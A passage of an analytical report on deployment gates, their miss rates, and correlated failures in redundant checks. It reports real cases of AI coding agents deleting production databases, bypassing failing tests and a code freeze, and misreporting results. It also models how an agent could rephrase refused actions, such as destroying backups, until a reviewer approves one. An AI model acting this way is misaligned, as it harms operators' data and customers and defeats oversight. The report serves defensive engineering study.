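| Lost verdict | Google, 2016 | Yes: no rollout without a pass for that exact configuration | Yes, if its result took another route | Not alone: spare capacity hid the damage from a staged rollout |
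| Defective checker | Facebook, 2021 | Unknown: the company never described the bug | Probably: a separate cap on drained routers | Yes: commands limited to one part of the backbone |
| Stale check | Amazon, 2025 | Yes: compare plan numbers during each update | Yes: confirm that a plan is unused before deleting it | Little: one DNS record served the whole region |
| Check too early | Microsoft, 29 October 2025 | Yes: wait for background work to finish | Only if it covered that work | Yes: slower stages |
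| Lowered risk rating | Rogers, 2022 | Probably: a High rating would have required a laboratory test | Yes: a limit on routes in the core routers | Only with separate cores |
| Bypass | Microsoft, 9 October 2025 | Only a rule that closed the manual route | Yes: a trial on each server | Yes: a cleanup in stages |

These judgements are made with hindsight. At Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the useful rules concern when a check runs, which version it covers and whether anyone can bypass it. Tightening a threshold, the usual response to a missed fault, would not have helped.

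Limiting the reach of a failure can also be expensive. According to Xona Partners, sharing one core between mobile and wired services, as Rogers did, is a common way to balance cost with performance. Rogers decided after its outage to build a second core for mobile service, and the work was unfinished two years later.

### How many faulty changes get through

Let N be the number of changes, p the share of them that would do harm, and m the miss rate, which is the share of harmful changes that the gate lets through. The expected number of false approvals is then

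N × p × m.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, 1% of them are faulty and the automated check misses 10% of the faulty ones. The company can expect 10 of its 100 faulty changes to go live. If AI agents raise the volume to 100,000 changes and the two rates stay the same, it can expect 100 faulty changes to go live. It could get back to 10 by cutting the miss rate to 1% or the fault rate to 0.1%.

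As Google's lost verdict showed, the miss rate has to be measured for the whole gate. If a canary misses 5% of harmful changes and 5% of its verdicts are lost, the gate stops 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of harmful changes, so its miss rate is about twice the canary's own.

The formula also treats all faults alike. Engineers usually estimate a miss rate from faults they already know about. CrowdStrike's tests might have scored very well by that measure in June 2024, because nobody had thought of a missing 21st input.

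### The chance that an approved change is faulty

An engineer looking at a single approved change needs a different figure, and it depends on false blocks as well. Suppose the gate also stops 1% of harmless changes. Of the 9,900 harmless changes in the example, it blocks 99 and approves 9,801. Adding the 10 false approvals gives 9,811 approved changes, so the chance that any one of them is faulty is 10 ÷ 9,811, or about 0.1%. With b for the rate of false blocks, the general formula is

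p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − b)).

The approval has cut the chance of a fault from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. But the gate has blocked 90 faulty changes and 99 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its blocks were false. If engineers were more careful and only 0.1% of their changes were faulty, about 92% of the blocks would be false. Good engineers can therefore come to distrust the gate even though it correctly approves 99% of harmless changes.

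If each approved change has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, a company that approves 1,000 changes a day will release one faulty change a day on average. If those faulty changes reach every user within seconds, as Cloudflare's configuration once did, the company has a worldwide outage most days. When each can affect only 1% of users, it takes roughly a hundred of them to do as much damage as one such outage.

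Expected harm is the number of false approvals multiplied by the average damage from each, so halving the blast radius helps as much as halving the miss rate. Halving the blast radius is often easier, because nobody has to know in advance what the fault will be. Releasing changes in small stages can reduce harm even more than this calculation suggests, because damage can grow faster than the number of machines affected. Users moved to another site when Facebook lost one, but losing all of them also left its engineers without the tools they needed for the repair.

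### When a second check helps

A company that finds a 10% miss rate too high may add a second check with the same miss rate and require both to approve. If the two make their mistakes independently, both miss a faulty change 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, and the expected false approvals fall from 10 to 1. False blocks rise from 99 to 197, because either check can now stop a harmless change.

Two checks are independent if the second is no more likely to miss a fault when the first has missed it. The rate at which both checks miss a fault is always the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate *on the changes the first one missed*. That last rate may be far above 10%, and a company that tests each check separately will never measure it.

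Suppose 5 of the 100 faulty changes do harm only under peak load, and both checks run on idle machines. Neither can catch those 5. Each check also misses 5 of the other 95, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. If the checks err independently on the 95, both miss about 0.26 of them. Here is what happens to the expected false approvals as the company adds more checks of the same kind:

| Number of checks | If all errors are independent | With the shared blind spot |
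|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The second check cuts false approvals by half instead of nine-tenths, and the third adds almost nothing. One test under realistic load would help more than either, even if it were bad at catching other faults.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers had long hoped that people working separately would make independent errors. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. A system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

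Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple missile-defence system. The program had to examine radar echoes, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

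The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values differed. They estimated that a million such unusual events might correspond to about 20 years of real use.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would have been expected if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

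Some pairs of programs were much worse than you would expect from the totals. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all of the same inputs. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure. Although the Irvine program was correct 99.9% of the time, using it to check the Virginia program would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures.

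The students made similar mistakes in difficult places without copying one another. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, some measured the angle between them and allowed for 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds.

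The experimenters found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. They suggest that testing may remove unusual, individual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. If so, a series of checks has a similar problem, because the faults that reach the last check are the ones that were hard for earlier checks to detect.

Two checks can miss the same faulty changes even without a complete blind spot, when some changes are harder to catch than others. Suppose each check misses 2% of easy faulty changes and 18% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each check then misses 10% on average. Both miss 0.04% of the easy changes and 3.24% of the hard ones, or 1.64% overall, rather than the 1% given by multiplying their average miss rates, even though neither check influences the other. The joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance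 in miss rate between easy and hard changes, so it equals the square alone only if every faulty change is equally hard to catch.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that its student programmers had worked casually, that the problem was too small, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few for critical software. They argued that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use.

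In their 1990 paper *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted theirs had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures coincided. That is a serious gap, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input.

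They could also point to a replication in which NASA researchers and four universities produced 20 programs, using a method close to the one the critics favoured, and again found that failures were not independent. The resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that redundancy's success with hardware does not show it will work for software, because spare parts wear out at different times, whereas a design fault is there from the start.

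The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines do not represent a company building a large system well. But they offered no data showing that professionals fail independently, and one Irvine participant with more than ten years' experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none.

Knight and Leveson's figures show that redundancy reduced failures, but by much less than the simple theory predicts. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, as the theory assumes, the vote would have failed on only about one in a million.

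A gate has one advantage over a voting system: it does not have to determine which check is right. When two programs for railway signals in the Gothenburg area gave different results, the signals turned red. A company can likewise stop a change when any check rejects it. This works well when the checks disagree, but gives no protection when they all approve a faulty change.

### The same experiment with AI agents

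Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try the idea again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

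Failures coincided on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Using a different language or a different company's agent did not remove the problem. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents made the same geometry mistake. When asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

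Ron and colleagues call their result strong evidence that the method is useful, because voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the average overstates the benefit, because a single very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. At the 95th percentile, where the shared mistakes matter, voting hardly reduced the number of failures, from 429 for one program to 419 for three. Also, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so most of the trios without failures contained at least two of these programs and did not need diversity to succeed.

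The models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but many of them could still share the mistakes that remain, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. An operator who has one model review another's actions should therefore test the pair together, on faults the first model has made.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their 1986 study came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Ron and colleagues, however, traced some of the agents' failures to one ambiguous passage in the specification. A flaw in a specification can mislead any number of checks built from it. If CrowdStrike had commissioned three validators based on the same definitions file, all three would probably have expected 21 inputs.

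### How little a short record proves

Four clean deployments of named-pipe rules had reassured CrowdStrike before the July 2024 update. If each new rule has a probability f of causing a failure, the chance of four successes in a row is (1 − f)⁴. A common statistical convention is to rule out values of f that would make such a record rarer than 1 in 20. Setting (1 − f)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives f ≈ 0.53, so four clean deployments are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 53%.

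The 53% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Years of experience with other rules gave CrowdStrike reason to expect that far fewer than half of its rules would crash computers, but the four deployments added little to that evidence. By the same calculation, Rogers' five successful phases would allow a failure rate of up to 45%.

The number of clean trials needed rises quickly. When n is large, the upper limit is close to 3 ÷ n:

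| Clean trials in a row | Highest failure rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The third row matches the acceptance test that Knight and Leveson used. Their worst program passed it despite failing on almost 1% of inputs. A program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The same limits apply to the check itself. If engineers plant 20 faulty changes and the check stops all of them, its true miss rate could still be 14%. It would have to stop 29 out of 29 to show that the rate is below 10%, and that result would apply only to the kinds of fault they planted.

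All these figures assume that the trials resemble the next change. None of CrowdStrike's four earlier rules had used field 21, so there had been no trials for the fault that mattered, and the upper limit on its failure rate was 100%. Before relying on a clean record, an engineer should check which parts of the new change had also been used in earlier ones.

No practical record is long enough to show that a disaster is very rare. Butler and Finelli make this argument about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. American aviation regulators require that critical systems on airliners fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers could combine several less reliable versions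 of the software and calculate the overall failure rate from theirs, but only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either.

Few companies need their configuration changes to be as safe as an airliner. But a company that wants to show that fewer than one approval in a million causes a worldwide outage would need about 3 million comparable approvals without such an outage, and software rarely stays the same long enough to collect that many.

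### An agent that tries again

The calculations so far allow each faulty change one chance to pass. An AI agent that meets a refusal may propose another way to finish its task. If an action reviewer misses a share m of harmful actions and the agent makes k different harmful attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ,

provided that the misses are independent. With a miss rate of 10%, an invented figure, five attempts give 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Twenty-two attempts give 90%. Cutting the miss rate to 1% reduces the figure for five attempts to about 5%, but a fast agent would need only 69 attempts to have an even chance.

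Suppose an agent is told to clear a full disk and tries to delete the backups, but the reviewer refuses. The agent might then write a script that deletes them, set the backup system to keep copies for zero days, shrink the storage volume, or move the files to a folder that the system empties every night. Each of these would destroy the backups, but the agent would treat them as four new solutions to a storage problem.

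The 41% figure can be too high. A reviewer with fixed rules gives an identical command the same answer every time, so the chance of approval stays at 10% even if the agent repeats the command five times. The chance also stays near 10% if the agent tries five different methods and the reviewer either understands that the backups are at stake and refuses them all, or doesn't understand this and approves the first. Correlated errors make a second check less useful, but here they help the operator, because an agent that has been refused once is likely to be refused again.

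It can also be too low. A refusal often includes a reason, which the agent can use to write something more acceptable. If the miss rate over five attempts rises from 10% to 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. A language model reviewer may also give different answers to the same request, so even an exact repeat can succeed. And an agent may divide a harmful action into steps that look harmless individually, so a miss rate for single actions would describe the risk poorly.

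An operator could reduce the 41% to 27% by stopping the agent after three refusals. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, a session of 300 harmless actions has about a 58% chance of reaching three refusals, so the operator would interrupt most long jobs for no reason. Counting only consecutive refusals would almost eliminate these interruptions, but an agent that runs a harmless command between attempts would never reach the limit. Operators could instead count refusals separately for each thing at risk, so that trying to destroy the backups in five different ways counts as five attempts.

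## How often automated checks stop bad changes: studies of many incidents

Calculating a check's miss rate requires counting both the harmful changes it stopped and those it let through. Outage reports include only the misses. When a check works, an engineer gets an error message and corrects the change, and the company has no outage to report. The seven outages at Google, Facebook, CrowdStrike, Rogers, Amazon and Microsoft could have happened whether the companies' checks normally stopped half of all harmful changes or 999 in every 1,000.

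Larger collections of incidents also don't show how often checks stop harmful changes. Govindan and colleagues found that nearly 70 of Google's 103 network failures happened during a planned operation, such as a software rollout or a router upgrade, on the equipment that failed. Google scheduled 58 of these operations in a typical week, or about 6,000 over the two-year study at that pace. Govindan and colleagues warn readers not to calculate a failure rate from such figures, which here would be one failure for every 86 operations. The 70 failures leave out repeats, because Google writes a report only on the first failure of each kind, and the 58 operations leave out some automated ones. Even an accurate failure rate would not show how many harmful operations the checks had stopped, because careful engineers with poor checks could have the same rate as careless engineers with good ones.

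*Incidents*, one practitioner's review of outages at their company, attributes about a third of the outages' impact to changes. The author still considers the failure rate low, because the company makes a few thousand changes every working day.

### Few typing mistakes reach users

Selection also distorts the mix of errors that incident studies find. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report that, in their experience with hundreds of incidents caused by configuration, few came from typos or other trivial mistakes. They credit review and validation for this.

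Suppose a company's engineers make 1,000 typing mistakes and 100 subtle errors in a year, and its checks stop 99% of the typing mistakes but only 40% of the subtle errors. Ten typing mistakes and 60 subtle errors go live, so typing mistakes cause one in seven of the year's incidents. Because the incident reports leave out the 990 typing mistakes that the checks stopped, someone reading them might conclude that the checks were hardly worth running.

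*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes four layers of protection for configuration: validators, review by a colleague, sandbox tests for changes to user-facing products, and a canary. The canary might test a change on 20 servers, then on a cluster of thousands. It could fail the change if people using the new setting clicked on links less often than everyone else.

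Configuration still accounted for 16% of Facebook's high-impact incidents over three months, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of Tang and colleagues' paper. The paper sorts the errors into obvious mistakes, subtle errors whose effects are hard to predict, and valid changes that exposed a bug in the code. Xu and Legunsen (2019), in *Configuration Testing*, cite a figure of 22% for the last group. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* (2020) cites the same study as finding that more than half of the faulty settings were subtle and formally valid, so less than half were obvious mistakes.

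That paper also describes an outage that began when a new setting turned on tracing for every user request. Tracing records in detail what a program does, and the extra work quickly overloaded the web servers and databases. The setting had already passed a canary on a small test cluster, where it caused no dramatic symptoms.

Continuous Delivery 2.0 mentions a Facebook canary that halted a rollout after it detected overflowing logs. In another case, the canary rejected a change, but the engineer ignored the result and the change caused crashes. Neither case shows how often the checks stop harmful changes. Facebook would have needed to count the harmful changes that the four layers stopped to turn the 16% into a miss rate.

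### Replaying known failures

Researchers can more closely estimate how often a check misses harmful changes by running it on changes they know to be harmful. Xu and Legunsen proposed doing this with tests that run the software with the exact setting a company is about to deploy.

One example comes from HDFS, a system for storing files across many machines. One setting names a key file that HDFS needs when a standby server takes over from a failed one. A validator could confirm that the file exists, is readable by the program and has the right format. A configuration test instead takes an existing test of the takeover, replaces the sample file with the real one and tries to open a connection. If anything about the file is wrong, the connection fails, even if nobody wrote a rule for that fault.

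HDFS itself checked none of these conditions. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that many systems do not check such settings at startup, because the systems need them only after something else has failed. An error in one of these settings stays hidden until the company depends on its backup.

Sun and colleagues built 7,974 configuration tests from the existing tests of five systems and replayed 64 real failures. The tests caught 62 of them (96.9%), though with a sample of this size, the true miss rate could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The tests also caught valid settings that exposed a bug in the code, which a validator cannot do because nothing is wrong with the setting.

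The 64 failures had all been noticed, reported and traced to a setting. The sample therefore excludes failures that nobody could explain, which may be the hardest to catch. Small tests like these are also poorly suited to finding faults that appear only under heavy traffic. The result is good evidence for running a new setting in the real software, as CrowdStrike and Microsoft now do, but it doesn't show what share of bad changes an automated check misses in daily use.

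### Gandalf: a gate that counted its catches

Microsoft uses Gandalf to decide whether software rollouts on Azure, its cloud platform, should continue. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report both what Gandalf stopped and what it missed, so their data come closest to a real miss rate.

Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several on the same day. When machines began to fail, any of these rollouts could be responsible, or none of them. Gandalf deals with this in three steps:

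1. It forecasts the normal number of each kind of error from the past 30 days, and flags a count more than four standard deviations away from the forecast.
2. It looks for the rollout most likely to be responsible. Each error counts as a vote for rollouts that reached the same machine shortly before it, and as a vote against those that arrived afterwards. Errors within an hour of a rollout have the most weight. Gandalf also drops a suspect unless at least 80% of the machines with the error fit that rollout's timing and location.
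3. A classifier trained on past rollouts decides whether the damage to machines, clusters and customers is serious enough to stop the suspected rollout.

A fast version of this analysis covers the hour before and after each deployment and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower version looks at 30 days of data. In one case, an update to a network program made machines crash between 24 and 72 hours after they received it, and Gandalf still identified the rollout that caused the crashes. In the October 2025 Azure Front Door incident, the health checks had finished before the first crash.

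Li and colleagues give the most detail for the services that manage Azure's machines. In 2018 Gandalf judged more than 1,200 deployments of these services, each to one region. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two faulty deployments. If each alarm concerned one deployment, the results were:

| | Faulty | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf stopped it | 37 | 2 |
| Gandalf approved it | 2 | about 1,160 |

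Precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 37 of 39, or 94.9%. Recall, the share of faulty deployments that the gate stopped, was also 37 of 39, but Li and colleagues give it as 99.8%. Their figure matches the share of *approvals* that were right. A recall of 99.8% would mean the gate missed one faulty deployment in 500, but the counts show that it missed about one in 20.

Gandalf was still very useful. About one in 30 of the deployments it checked was faulty, compared with only about one in 600 of those it approved. The changes had already passed testing, since Gandalf is the last of Azure's four layers of protection. But 39 faulty deployments are a small sample, and the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The two known misses are also only the ones that somebody later noticed.

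For software on the machines that run customers' programs, Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. By 100% recall they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so a faulty rollout that did modest damage would not count as a miss. They also report that, of the bad rollouts Gandalf detected, it blocked 99.2% before production.

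Catches are hard to count because once a check stops a rollout, nobody sees the damage the change would have done, and engineers have to judge whether the alarm was right. Microsoft's Gandalf once stopped an update to the service that allocates computing power, but the responsible team believed the errors were unrelated, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage. The team then investigated more thoroughly and found that its update was at fault, but without the second alarm, Microsoft might have recorded the first as false.

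### Missing checks and failed checks

This report includes the outages at Google, Facebook and CrowdStrike because each involved a check that failed, so they do not show whether failed checks cause more outages than missing ones.

Microsoft researchers compared the two causes for monitoring. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh and colleagues, examined serious incidents in a large cloud service and asked, among other things, why monitoring had failed to detect them. Satarin's 2023 slides on the study give the figures for 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting service:

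| Why monitoring did not detect the incident | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| It did detect it | 52.0% |
| Unclear | 11.8% |
| The monitor had a bug | 10.5% |
| No monitor existed | 8.6% |
| The system did not collect the necessary data | 8.6% |
| Monitoring could not detect this kind of fault | 4.6% |
| The effect was outside the service | 4.0% |

Missing monitors and missing data account for 26 incidents, and faulty monitors account for 16. This suggests that gaps in monitoring are more common than faulty monitors, but the 18 unclear cases could change which is more common. The researchers also excluded about 35% of incidents because their reports were incomplete, and teams with poor reports may well have poor monitoring.

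These figures cover monitors, which detect harm after it has begun, not gates. In more than half of the incidents, monitoring worked but customers still had a serious problem. The incident reports recommended automating tests (about 32%) more often than automating alerts (15%), presumably because a test can stop a fault before release.

Some of Google's failures followed a check that gave the wrong result. Before an operation, engineers estimated whether the remaining network could carry the traffic. For one job on a cluster's power supply, they planned to turn off 30% of the switches at a time and expected to lose about 30% of capacity. The loss was more than 50% because of how the power and network connections were laid out. Google later replaced these estimates with an automated tool.

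Automation also introduced errors. In another case, Google had introduced a new way of grouping network links, but an upgrade script still followed the old sequence and cut a whole cluster off from both of the company's long-distance networks. Govindan and colleagues sorted the causes of the 103 failures into 19 categories, and no category accounted for more than 13. The case reports are similarly varied, so no single improvement to a check would have prevented most of the outages.

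Whether a check was missing or failed can also depend on how the incident is described. CrowdStrike's validator failed when it approved a faulty rule, but a check was also missing because nothing compared the validator's list of inputs with the sensor's. Either way, the remedy is a check that can detect the fault. An extra check helps much less when engineers ignore a correct refusal, as they did at Facebook and Azure in these studies and again at Azure Front Door on 9 October 2025.

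### How far the figures carry over

A company that installed Gandalf could not expect Microsoft's results, because Azure's engineers had told the system which errors mattered most for their own services. In a test on rollouts from early 2019, Li and colleagues removed these adjustments for new kinds of error. Precision barely changed, but recall fell by 73%. The adjustments took little work but required people who knew the services well.

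Google found that its risk assessments were substantially more accurate for the networks it had built itself than for the one that used other manufacturers' routers, because its engineers could not see exactly how those routers would behave.

Newer research still relies on the older figures. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that look after live services. Its mix of faults comes from the 152 Teams incidents, although the agents run two online shops and a railway booking system. Every faulty code change in the test first passes the service's unit tests.

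The main studies also predate AI agents that change live systems on their own. Programs already submitted 39% of configuration changes at Facebook in 2015, but people had written those programs for particular jobs. An agent may make fewer typing mistakes than an engineer but just as many subtle errors. In the earlier example, the checks missed 70 of 1,100 harmful changes, or about 6%. If an agent made only 100 typing mistakes but the same 100 subtle errors, they would miss 61 of 200, or about 30%. The company would have slightly fewer incidents, but each harmful change would be almost five times as likely to get through.

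## AI agents with access to live systems: what the checks did

AI agents have deleted live data and interrupted services, but in most of the well-documented cases no automated check approved the harmful action. Either nothing checked the action before it ran, or the agent or its operator bypassed the safeguard. These cases are therefore less useful than the CrowdStrike and Microsoft outages for understanding how a check fails when it does run.

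### Replit: a freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin ran a 12-day experiment in building software with an AI agent from Replit. During a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, the agent deleted his production database, which held the live data. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

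According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and production databases. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also built a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. These fixes suggest that the freeze had been only an instruction to the agent, and that nothing was in place to reject its commands.

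The agent's reports were unreliable too. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. He also accused it of covering bugs with invented data and of lying about a unit test. A test gives little protection if the operator learns its result only from the agent whose work it tests.

### PocketOS: a safeguard on one route but not the other

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is meant for testing changes away from customers. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what the agent did next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

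The agent encountered a mismatch in its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required a token, a digital key that lets a program give commands to Railway, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. The agent then deleted the production database with a single command, which took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

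The backups stored with the volume also seemed to be gone. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered all the data. It keeps separate disaster backups off site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab says Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake on its website, where it waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person had deleted. But when a program sent the same command directly, Railway erased the volume immediately. The company has since added the delay to direct commands.

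Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. A token limited to staging would probably have protected the production database. But Crane's complaint is partly right, because none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to changing domains.

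When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. A language model generates such an explanation only after it is asked, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the action. However, one of the rules the agent quoted was too narrow. It told the agent never to run destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent had deleted the volume through Railway, which the rule did not mention. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems receiving its commands have to enforce the limits.

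### Kiro: approvals that did not apply

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*).

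Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a command typed by hand. It told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts differ more about blame than about the safeguards. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. It has not said whether Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment. If it did, the engineer may have approved the deletion, but a senior AWS employee's remark that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" makes this less likely.

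Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, so correcting the role was worthwhile whoever was to blame. But an engineer asked to repair a live service would normally look for a less drastic fix first.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon denied that the outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in the company. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on later incidents at Amazon. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

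### An agent that skipped failing tests

The most detailed record of an agent bypassing checks comes from a much smaller system. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Christopher Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building Zabriskie, an app for concert-goers, with AI agents. A feature that was supposed to mark concerts as live when they began kept breaking.

On 2 April 2026 Meiklejohn told Claude Code that a band was on stage but the app wasn't showing the concert as live. The agent fetched the address of the production database and changed the concert's status directly. This broke its rule that all database changes must go through migrations, saved scripts that developers can review and test. The direct change also removed the only chance to see whether the repaired code worked, because the concert was already marked as live.

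On other occasions when Meiklejohn reported an urgent problem, the agent merged changes before the tests had finished, or used an administrator option to merge them even though the tests had failed. When he challenged it, the agent could state the rule it had broken and the reason for the rule.

In 31 of the 64 incidents Meiklejohn logged, the agent released something without verifying it, and in 19 it broke a rule it already had. Some incidents involved both. He believes urgency makes an agent favour quick visible results over correct procedure. His log supports this only weakly, because he did not give the agent the same tasks with and without urgent wording, and part of his evidence is the agent's own explanation.

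Meiklejohn's evidence about remedies is more useful. When he asked the agent to avoid repeating a mistake, it wrote itself a reminder to be more careful. He found that such reminders did not work, and that some kinds of incident became rarer only after he added automatic barriers, such as a program that blocks direct writes to the database. The failing tests had been correct, but the agent used its administrator privileges to override them.

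One case from the same project does involve a false approval. Cursor had written a migration that added concerts to the database, with a condition to skip any already there. The condition compared venue names exactly, so "St. Augustine Amphitheatre" did not match "The St. Augustine Amphitheatre" and the migration created a second copy of a concert. The app marked the copy as live, and fans who had signed up for the original received no notification. As with CrowdStrike's validator, the check worked as written but its rule was wrong, and in this case an agent had written both the check and the change.

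### Few cases of false approval

| Case | Safeguard | What happened to it | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Written instructions only | Nothing enforced them | No check |
| PocketOS, 2026 | 48-hour delay on the website | Did not cover direct commands | No check on that route |
| Kiro, 2025 | Second person's approval | Nobody required it | Bypassed |
| Zabriskie, urgent fixes | Automated tests | The agent overruled them | Bypassed |
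| Zabriskie, duplicate concert | Condition against duplicates | Let the copy through | Approved |

The last group contains one case, from one developer's app. The closest parallels among the large outages are Microsoft's on 9 October 2025, when engineers bypassed a working check, and Rogers' in 2022, when a change received less scrutiny because it was rated low risk. The agent cases offer little evidence of how often a check that runs would wrongly approve an agent's action.

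This group excludes permission checks because they examine who is giving a command, not whether the command is sensible. Railway's system worked as configured when it verified that the token was valid and allowed deletions, as did Amazon's access controls when they accepted the engineer's role.

Like the outage reports, public reports of damage by agents omit what the checks stopped, such as the actions that Anthropic's reviewer has blocked. Surveys do not supply this information either. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders linked AI coding tools to a recent production incident, but the survey came from a company that sells debugging software and was not limited to agents acting on live systems.

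### The patch outages of November 2026

AI can also strain the checks even when people make all the changes. Over six days in November 2026, the US aviation regulator halted departures nationwide, Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide, several large American banks had problems with online services, and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that officials had not tied any of the failures to hackers.

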